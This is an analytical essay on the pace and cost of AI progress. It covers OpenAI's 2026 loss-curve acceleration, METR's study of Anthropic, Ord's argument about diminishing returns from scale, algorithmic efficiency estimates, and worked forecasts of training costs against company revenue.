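Even with these figures, separating C from Q would be difficult. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements in method save little compute in small training runs and far more in large ones. In his hypothetical example, a design that activates only part of the network for each token makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 FLOP and 4 times as efficient at 10^25. If a company adopted this design while scaling up, it would see one large drop in loss, and the share due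 to the design would depend on the scale at which the company measured the saving. Such a design also changes the slope of the curve, so the formula's use of the same Q at every scale is a simplification.

### Explanations for the faster fall

In a footnote that gives no breakdown, OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute that had begun to produce results, and to a lesser extent to automation.

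gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a reply to METR on the forum LessWrong, reaches a similar conclusion from public information. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model codenamed Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at the same time. Spud dates from about March 2026, close to the break in METR's fit. gw also considers it common knowledge that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Once the company fixed the problem, it could apply two years of accumulated improvements and use computing capacity that had grown in the meantime. gw infers that five to six months separated Spud from the pretraining behind GPT-6.2, which leaves enough time for another very large training run.

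gw doesn't claim to have proved this, and calls it the null hypothesis that other explanations have to beat. It is a good one. It explains the flat years as well as the fast one, and the decomposition above requires slow earlier growth in any case. The evidence for it is indirect, however, since it depends on remarks by executives and on guesses about which model is which. It also makes a prediction: once OpenAI has used up the backlog, the loss should fall more slowly again.

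Anthropic's loss curve gives some support to the backlog explanation. Techkoll reports that METR thinks Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. METR thinks part of the difference may be that OpenAI's loss was fairly flat before 2026, while Anthropic's kept falling. If a new method or AI assistance available to everyone had caused the whole acceleration, the breaks in the two companies' curves should look more alike. A backlog at one company would make the break sharper in that company's curve.

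Better methods and data probably contributed, as OpenAI's mention of long-term research suggests. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) found that between 2019 and 2025, better data made small training runs 12 times as efficient, and better models made them 3.7 times as efficient. Raw compute seems to have constrained Anthropic less than one might expect. According to IT之家, Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP in training, and many used far less. The report doesn't include the compute used for the largest models or any figure for OpenAI.

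OpenAI also reports "meaningful design contributions" from AI to its most recent models, though it thinks automation was a minor cause of the acceleration overall. Pachocki thinks AI could conceivably produce a rapid series of fundamental advances in pretraining as soon as 2027. He draws an analogy with mathematics, where results began to arrive in quick succession once the models were good enough, and notes that deep learning researchers have often missed simple ideas for years. He also acknowledges that deep learning depends more on experiments than mathematics does. Because he is forecasting future advances, they can't explain a break that had already happened in February 2026.

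The measurements might exaggerate the break. Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of OpenAI's graph may be an artefact, and OpenAI acknowledges that its held-out sample is small. Sample size matters less when every model is tested on the same code, because a passage that is unusually hard for one model tends to be hard for the others. The drop from 0.91 to 0.76 is also more than seven times the variation of about 0.02 that Kaplan and colleagues estimated between repeated runs. The sample could still be unrepresentative. If newer models trained on a larger share of code, or on code more like OpenAI's, their loss on it would fall faster than their loss on other text. Microsoft's model also scored well below GPT-4's loss, which makes accidental training on the test code a less likely explanation for the low numbers.

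A change of tokenizer could have flattened the early part of the graph. OpenAI gave GPT-4o a new tokenizer with a larger vocabulary and therefore longer tokens on average. If the new tokens contain 5% more code each, GPT-4's loss of 0.91 would be about 0.96 in the new units, and the improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-4o would be about 0.05 instead of 0.006. Unless OpenAI has already adjusted for this, the correction would make the line before 2026 steeper and reduce METR's sevenfold acceleration to roughly fourfold. It would not remove the break, because the fast decline began long after the switch.

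### Why the capability indices did not break too

If lower loss makes models more capable, measures of ability should rise faster when loss suddenly starts falling faster. Techkoll reports that METR looked for such a change in the Epoch Capabilities Index and its own METR Capability Index, and found no break in either at that time. Epoch AI's index had sped up earlier, when reasoning models arrived and OpenAI's loss was nearly flat.

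In a METR research note of 5 December 2026, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich proposed an explanation. Models differ both in how well they predict the next token and in how well they use extra output tokens, for instance to reason through a problem or check an answer. Both indices let a model write at length, so either ability can raise its score. According to the note, the balance between the two abilities has varied over time in OpenAI's models.

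The scores Kaplan published fit this account for the period from GPT-4o to o3, when ability rose a lot while loss barely changed. If gains from longer reasoning slowed in 2026 and lower loss became the main source of progress, the indices could have kept rising at the same pace even though loss was falling several times faster.

A rough calculation suggests that those other gains would have to slow a lot, or that reducing loss improves scores less than it seems to. GPT-4.5's loss was 0.028 nats lower than GPT-4o's, and its score was 10 points higher. At that rate, a yearly fall of 0.156 nats would alone add 56 points a year, but Epoch AI's index rose by only 12.5 points in the ten months to June 2026. The comparison uses one pair of models and two versions of the index, but it counts against the idea that a given fall in loss always adds the same amount of ability. It also fits poorly with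 Pachocki's expectation that each nat of reduction will add more ability as models approach the floor, unless the floor is still far away.

METR presents its account as a hypothesis, in a format it reviews less thoroughly than its reports. A better test would hold the number of output tokens fixed and compare the models again. If the hypothesis is right, scores under a tight token limit should follow the loss more closely and start rising faster in 2026.

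### METR's study of Anthropic

METR had much better access to Anthropic's internal records than the public has to either company's. Its October 2026 assessment examined model ability and the causes of progress, and the published part contains little about loss. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people spent more than eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews, and examined data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI.

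The 1.9-fold speed-up in Anthropic's capability scores since October 2025 has a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, which covers statistical uncertainty for one method of analysis. Other reasonable choices gave speed-ups from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggests this last figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than others. Overall, METR judges that progress on well-specified tasks has about doubled in speed, but it would not be surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

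METR's conclusion that faster growth in training compute did not cause the change implies only that compute growth did not speed up, not that it stopped. Suppose the index rises in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute, and that compute and better methods contributed equally to its growth before October 2025. If compute's contribution stays the same, better methods must contribute 2.8 times as much as before for the index to rise 1.9 times as fast. The acceleration is therefore compatible with an unchanged power law in compute, as is the break in OpenAI's loss.

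It is less certain how much of this extra progress came from AI. METR guesses about 80% as of October 2026, but believes other factors influenced the acceleration in late 2025. Part of the evidence comes from employees who used Anthropic's best internal model and estimated, on average, that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to the Indian Express. Since overall progress had only doubled in speed, either these estimates are far too high or most of the time saved was on work that was not holding research back. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary on the study, includes METR's own warning that such reports are hard to interpret.

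Others see a jump in the data where METR draws a steeper line. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) replotted the scores and found that they fit quite well if ability jumped with Anthropic's larger Mythos models and then grew 1.63 times as fast as before. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes Anthropic's statement that the gains it could identify in Mythos Preview came from human research, without significant help from AI. If human researchers caused a one-time jump, less of the acceleration would be due to AI. The same would be true if reinforcement learning gave a delayed boost, as nostalgebraist suggests.

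Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that might settle these disputes from the public version. To separate C from Q, one needs data on training compute, and on algorithmic efficiency and model strength in both pretraining and reinforcement learning, all of which METR had. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make the work harder to check, but argues that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help others go faster. Full publication might not settle the disputes, since METR reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

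## What past gains imply for the cost of the next ones

The argument that AI progress must soon become too expensive combines a scaling law with the history of the GPT models. Most of it comes from Ord's *The Scaling Paradox*. Its premises are:

- Error falls as a power law in compute with a small exponent. On Kaplan and colleagues' curve, halving the loss takes a million times the compute.
- Developers paid for past improvements with huge increases in compute. GPT-2 took about 4 × 10^21 FLOP, GPT-3 took 3 × 10^23 and GPT-4 took 2 × 10^25, so each used about 70 times as much as its predecessor.
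- The next improvement of the same size will therefore take about 1.4 × 10^27 FLOP, and the one after that about 10^29.
- The benefits will not grow fast enough to cover these costs.

If all of this is true, progress has to stall within a few generations. Ord thinks progress per dollar is probably getting worse, but he doesn't accept the premise about benefits, because he thinks the value of better models may grow much faster than their measured quality.

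### What 70 times the compute buys

The millionfold figure is for halving the whole loss, whereas halving the reducible loss (the part above the floor) takes about 50 to 90 times the compute. One GPT generation, at 70 times the compute, therefore roughly halves the reducible loss, leaving 47% of it with the refitted Chinchilla exponent and 52% with the original. On Kaplan and colleagues' curve, the same increase lowers the whole loss by 19%. Both results describe the same increase in compute, so we can't judge from either percentage whether the increase was worthwhile.

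The argument's prediction for the next generation rests on the factor of 70, which is a historical observation rather than a fitted exponent, so it doesn't depend on the millionfold figure. If methods stay the same, someone who was impressed by the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 should expect another such step to cost about 70 times as much, not a million times.

Even the lower estimates of the compute needed to halve the reducible loss are uncertain. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) measured an exponent of 0.093 for small models after subtracting an estimated floor from the loss. It used different text and a different tokenizer from Hoffmann and colleagues. At that exponent, halving the reducible loss takes about 1,700 times the compute.

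### Expected and unexpected diminishing returns

In November 2024, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI's new model, codenamed Orion, had fallen short of the company's hopes. In Econlib's *the importance of diminishing returns*, the economist Scott Sumner connected the report to his doubts about training on ever more data. He argued that someone who has absorbed 10 well-chosen economics textbooks would not know even twice as much after reading 100.

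The pseudonymous writer Gwern replied below the post that returns had diminished from the start. Developers knew this in detail because they used the power laws to design their models. The rumours about Orion mattered only because they suggested that something had gone wrong beyond the diminishing returns the laws predict. Gwern makes the same distinction in *Scaling ‘Diminishing Returns’*, saying that people who use the phrase really mean results worse than the known power laws would give.

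On the refitted Chinchilla curve, ten times the compute should leave 66% of the reducible loss. A developer who gets this result has seen diminishing returns but can still use the curve to plan the next model. If 85% is left instead, the curve's prediction was wrong. If each further tenfold increase in compute also left 85%, halving the reducible loss would take about 18,000 times the compute, instead of the 49 times expected from the curve.

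Orion became GPT-4.5, and OpenAI's loss records allow a rough check of whether its gains fell short of the scaling law. GPT-4.5's loss was about 0.03 nats lower than GPT-4's. With the refitted exponent, 1.4 to 2 times as much effective compute would explain this, depending on whether the floor is 0.30 or 0.61 nats. If the new tokenizer made the improvement look smaller than it was, the range is 2 to 4 times. So if GPT-4.5 used ten times GPT-4's compute, returns were probably worse than the law implies, unless the exponent is smaller for code than for ordinary text. OpenAI has not published the compute of either model, so this check can't settle the matter.

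Gwern also listed more innocent explanations. A model with ten times GPT-4's compute would disappoint people who expected another hundredfold step, even if its loss were exactly what the scaling curve predicted. Or the loss might fall as predicted while benchmark scores or users' impressions failed to improve.

### A price list for coding ability

Further AI progress can look prohibitively expensive when expected diminishing returns are converted into dollars. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, estimated how often AI-written programs would pass their tests as the model's computing budget grew.

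| Computing budget | Pass rate | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | about 65% | 35% |
| $100 million | about 75% | 25% |
| $1 billion | about 80% | 20% |
| $1 trillion | about 90% | 10% |

The failure rate halves between the last two rows while the budget grows a thousandfold, which gives an exponent of 0.10. A trillion dollars is more than any company could spend on one model, so a 90% pass rate seems out of reach, judging by the table.

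When CSET published these figures, record scores had already passed all of them because people had found better ways to use existing models. The extrapolation may still have been right about what a larger budget would achieve with unchanged methods. But it was a poor guide to the price of a 90% pass rate, because nobody had to reach that rate by scale alone. The argument from poor returns also depends on methods staying unchanged, since it uses the factor of 70 as the price of the next generation.

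### How much came from better methods

Researchers measure how much a better method adds to effective compute by comparing the compute that the old and new methods need to reach the same loss. *Algorithmic progress in language models*, by Ho and colleagues, made this comparison statistically across hundreds of published models. Gundlach and colleagues report that it found methods became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, a factor of 2.83 a year.

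Ord multiplies Epoch AI's estimates of yearly growth in physical compute (fourfold) and efficiency (threefold) to get twelvefold yearly growth in effective compute.

The factor of 70 covers only the growth in physical compute from GPT-3 to GPT-4, which came out 2.8 years later. If efficiency tripled every year in between, better methods contributed another factor of about 22, and effective compute rose about 1,500-fold. Physical compute was then a smaller part of the improvement than assumed in the argument. But a developer who wanted to repeat the step without new methods would have to pay for the whole 1,500-fold increase. Past spending on GPT models therefore understates what progress would cost through scale alone, and the cost of the next generation depends heavily on whether efficiency keeps improving.

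Newer estimates of the yearly gain vary widely. Gundlach and colleagues estimate 2.1 times a year for the period Ho and colleagues studied. Multiplying Patel and Han's gains from data and models gives a 44-fold gain for small training runs between 2019 and 2025, or about 1.9 times a year. Epoch AI's estimate is much higher, at 6 times a year, which means developers need one-sixth as much compute each year. It is based on capability scores instead of loss, so it also includes gains from training after pretraining.

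The clearest example of gains from better methods alone is a competition to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on fixed hardware. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, 82 improvements since May 2024 have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. Hardware and spending on the run can't explain this 33-fold speedup, so all of it came from methods. But it was measured on one small model, and some of the methods may not help a large one.

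### A lower curve or a steeper one

Ord grants that algorithms improve but argues that these improvements don't change the scaling behaviour. If improving quality takes exponentially more compute, it still does after a year of algorithmic progress, which only reduces the constant in front to a third of its previous size.

The distinction between the constant and the exponent is important for long-term costs. A saving that is the same at every scale leaves the compute factor per halving unchanged, while a larger exponent reduces it. If old and new methods do equally well at some compute C₀, and the exponent is a for the old method and b for the new one, the old method needs

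(C/C₀)^(b/a − 1)

times as much compute as the new one to match its loss at C. With a = 0.155 and b = 0.178, for example, the saving is 2.8-fold at 1,000 times C₀ and 7.7-fold at a million times.

Gundlach and colleagues tested whether past improvements changed the scaling exponent or only made training more efficient by a constant factor. They trained one transformer with modern components and one with the components of 2017, and found nearly identical exponents. The newer components made training more efficient by a modest constant factor. Together, all the changes they tested, including the switch to the transformer, made a small model 7.9 times as efficient. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7 times, so the improvements overlapped.

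Ord's claim holds for most improvements but not for the most important one, the transformer. The team found that the transformer's advantage over the LSTM, the type of network that dominated language modelling before 2017, grew with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to get within 3.4 nats of the floor, and 29 times as much to get within 2.5 nats.

The switch from Kaplan and colleagues' recommended model sizes to Hoffmann and colleagues' also saved more at larger scales, though without changing the exponent.

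Extrapolated to 2023 budgets, the gains are 352-fold from the transformer, 3.7-fold from better model sizes and 2.6-fold from everything else counted, or about 3,400-fold together. On a logarithmic scale, the two changes whose benefit grows with compute, the transformer and better model sizes, account for 88% of the total. At a budget of 10^15 FLOP, the total gain is less than 100-fold, even with generous allowances for better data and tokenizers.

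The exact split is uncertain. The largest transformer had 29 million parameters, and training a model of that size on 20 tokens per parameter takes about 10^17 FLOP. Reaching 2023 models means extrapolating by a factor of about 100,000 in compute, so a small error in either exponent changes the result a lot. Far fewer people have studied how to scale LSTMs than transformers, so better settings might also narrow the gap. The direct evidence that the gap widens over the measured range is stronger than the evidence for the figure of 352.

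Epoch AI assumed in its analysis that better algorithms raise a model's capability by the same amount at every scale, but noted that they might instead make capability rise faster with compute. Testing this would require comparing frontier models trained with the same methods at very different scales, and there aren't enough such models.

### What efficiency gains depend on

If the benefit of an algorithm grows with compute, some apparent progress in algorithms comes from spending more on compute. Gundlach and colleagues give an example in which developers discover nothing new and keep training the same kind of transformer, twice as efficient as a standard one, on ever larger budgets. Its efficiency relative to an LSTM grows by about 63% a year, because the LSTM falls further behind as budgets rise. But it stays twice as efficient as the standard transformer, so yearly growth against that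 baseline is zero.

They conclude that limits on compute, whether from energy, chips or regulation, could also slow algorithmic progress. Researchers would lose some of the benefit of existing methods and might overlook new ones that help only at large scale. This weakens a common reply to the argument from poor returns, which is that better algorithms will sustain progress if compute becomes too expensive.

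Davidson thinks the effect is probably small for the efficiency figures that AI companies use. He guesses that a company compares its new model with last year's scaling curve. In his hypothetical example, the 2026 model uses 3 × 10^25 FLOP and the 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 to match it, so efficiency rose 3.3-fold. Part of this gain appeared only because the company tripled its compute. To measure the gain at constant compute, it would need to train a model with the 2026 methods on the 2025 budget of 10^25 FLOP. If the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10^25 to match that model, the gain is 2.5-fold.

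The bias is much smaller here than in comparisons with LSTMs, because compute grew only threefold between the measurements. Davidson's numbers are made up, so they show how the correction works but not how large it is. The 3.3 figure applies to a developer who will triple its budget, and the 2.5 figure applies to estimates of how fast AI would improve if budgets stopped growing.

Patel and Han add that measuring efficiency alone undervalues research on models, because much of that research makes large runs possible by preventing training from becoming unstable or running out of memory. Without such work, a developer might use 70 times the compute and not get the improvement that the scaling law predicts.

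Efficiency gains also cost money. METR estimated that each 1% speed-up in the small-model competition took about 16 hours of human work, worth roughly $2,500 and mostly spent on ideas that failed. The full 33-fold gain equals about 350 successive gains of 1%, or nearly $900,000 of labour. For frontier models, better data is a large part of the cost. Dwarkesh Podcast's *The sample efficiency black hole* describes an industry with billions of dollars in annual revenue that pays experts to write examples and grading criteria for individual skills.

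### A worked forecast

With the exponents that Hoffmann and colleagues published, halving the reducible loss takes 91 times the effective compute.

If physical compute grows fourfold a year and efficiency threefold, effective compute grows twelvefold, and the time needed is

ln 91 / ln 12 ≈ 1.8 years

Over 1.8 years, physical compute grows by a factor of 4^1.8, or about 12, and better methods supply the remaining factor of about 7. Without efficiency gains, the developer needs the full 91 times the physical compute, which takes ln 91 / ln 4 ≈ 3.3 years to reach.

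Computation also gets cheaper. Gundlach and colleagues take Moore's law, the long-running improvement in computer chips, to mean a 32-fold gain in ten years, or about 1.4-fold a year. If the price of an operation falls at that rate, the cost of the training run grows more slowly than its compute.

| Efficiency gain per year | Time to halve the reducible loss | Increase in physical compute | Increase in the cost of the run |
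|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.3 years | 91× | 29× |
| 1.9× | 2.2 years | 22× | 10× |
| 3× | 1.8 years | 12× | 7× |
| 6× | 1.4 years | 7× | 4× |

The cost of a run grows 2.8-fold a year in every row because the forecast fixes the growth in physical compute. Efficiency shortens the time that costs must grow before the developer gets the improvement.

The savings from efficiency gains compound with each halving. Suppose the current run costs $100 million. With threefold efficiency gains, the runs that complete the next three halvings cost about $660 million, $4.4 billion and $29 billion, and the last comes after 5.4 years. Without efficiency gains, they cost $2.9 billion, $87 billion and $2.6 trillion, and the last comes after nearly ten years. Large companies could afford the first series but would soon be unable to afford the second, even though both follow the same power law.

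Fourfold growth in physical compute may be too fast to last. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the AI computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. A developer's largest run can grow faster than the world's capacity only for a while, by taking a larger share of it. If physical compute grew 2.5-fold a year and efficiency threefold, the halving would take 2.2 years and about 8 times the physical compute.

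OpenAI had already run into this limit by 2025. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* explains that GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP of pretraining to continue the earlier trend, but used less than GPT-4.5 did. A run of that size would have tied up around half of OpenAI's chips for three months, when the company also needed them for serving customers and running experiments. Josh You of Epoch AI estimates that releasing a model with 100 times the compute every two years would require capacity to grow tenfold each year, which he considers unrealistic. Training models to reason was also a much cheaper way to improve them at the time. A shortage of chips and a better alternative would therefore explain the pause in pretraining growth at least as well as a failure of the scaling law would.

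### What companies spend and earn

Estimates of a model's cost vary widely because they cover different things. Willison (2025) reports that Anthropic said Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train and that later models would be much bigger. By May 2026, Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) said that developing a cutting-edge model cost multiple billions of dollars. The larger figure covers all of development, not just one training run.

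A company's total computing bill is larger still, because it includes serving customers. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, by Epoch AI's Josh You, finds that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of close to $40 billion. OpenAI's spending is growing about threefold a year.

Whether this is affordable depends on revenue. Digitec's *Anthropic's Q3 figures show a slowdown in growth* gives Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 as $33.2 billion, 13 times as much as in the same period of 2025. Revenue has therefore grown much faster than spending on compute, as Ord thought possible. Anthropic earned $1.70 in the third quarter for every dollar it spent on compute, according to a calculation in PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its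 IPO*.

That quarter also ended with a small operating loss of $567 million, on revenue of about $17 billion. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* attributes it partly to a $2 billion non-cash charge and $5 billion of expensive short-term computing capacity. The company bought that capacity because demand had exceeded its supply, so the loss is not evidence of poor returns to scale.

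The worked forecast gives a rough test of how long this can continue. The cost of the largest run grows 2.8-fold a year, so revenue has to grow by about 30% a quarter to keep the run at the same share of revenue. Anthropic's revenue grew by 144% in the second quarter and 47% in the third. Growth is still above 30%, but another slowdown of that size would take it well below. Spending on training could then still grow for some time by taking a larger share of revenue or using investors' money. At the end of September, Anthropic had $132 billion in cash and short-term investments and $895 billion in commitments, $70 billion of which is due within a year.

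The companies that build the data centres are in a similar position. Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* reports that Meta, Amazon, Oracle, Google and Microsoft spent $230 billion on capital investment in the third quarter of 2026, 118% more than a year earlier. It finds that AI revenue has grown faster than investment. But four of the five companies now invest more than the cash their operations generate, so they need outside money to continue.

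Meanwhile, customers pay less and less for the same ability. An Epoch AI study, described in Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing*, found that the price of answering graduate-level science questions at a fixed accuracy has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. Stewart (2026) writes in *The Epoch Brief* that this is a faster decline than for any other transformative technology in history.

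This figure can't be used to predict the cost of the next frontier model, because the price of an existing ability can fall sharply while the first model with a new ability costs more than any earlier model. Falling prices attract more customers, but they also leave a developer little time to recover the cost of a model before competitors offer the same ability for much less.

### Two readings of a dramatic gain

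Suppose a new model improves on its predecessor by as much as a 91-fold increase in compute would allow. If the developer achieved this entirely with physical compute, another gain of the same size will require multiplying compute by 91 again. If the gain came entirely from better methods, the new model used no more compute than the old one, and the next need not either, provided researchers can find further improvements of the same size. Users see the same gain in both cases, so people who cite impressive results as proof that scaling is cheap, or that it is about to stall, are making an assumption about how the developer achieved them.

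Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, which is less than five times Ord's figure for GPT-4. If compute had grown fourfold a year since GPT-4's release in March 2023, a model released three years later would have used about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP. backslashN (2026) adds in a LessWrong post, *backslashN's Shortform*, that the 10^26 limit includes reinforcement learning, so Anthropic hasn't moved a large part of the compute into a stage that the figure leaves out.

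In a reply to the post, Vladimir Nesov guesses that the models under the limit include Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.8. If he is right, METR's time horizon rose about 180-fold from GPT-4 to Opus 4.6 while training compute grew less than fivefold. That much extra compute, used only as efficiently as in GPT-4, could hardly have produced such a large gain.

Anthropic's McCandlish draws the same conclusion, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*. He says that outsiders overestimate how much compute Claude takes and that much of the recent improvement came from algorithms. He expects progress to speed up as AI does more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs don't grow much.

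However, Nesov points out that "most" models allows exceptions, and he thinks Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's most capable models, may well have used more than 10^26 FLOP. dprkay interprets the capability scores as showing that Anthropic's abrupt jump came with the Mythos models. If those models were also much larger, the jump fits the first reading, and another like it would be expensive. Scale could then also explain part of the ability of the many cheaper models, since developers can train small models on the outputs of large ones.

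The final training run is also a small part of Anthropic's spending. Even 20 runs at $100 million each would be only 5% of a $40 billion yearly computing bill. Much of the rest serves customers, but some pays for the experiments that make the final runs efficient. If a company has to triple its research spending each year to keep efficiency tripling, costs grow exponentially under the second reading too.

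Davidson measures the returns to research with a ratio, r, which is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs. If r is 1, doubling the inputs doubles efficiency, but if r is 0.5, doubling efficiency takes four times the inputs. A company with a high r can keep improving its models for a long time without larger training runs, while one with a low r can do so only by spending more and more on research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that METR saw no strong diminishing returns at Anthropic that would prevent research from accelerating further, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks.
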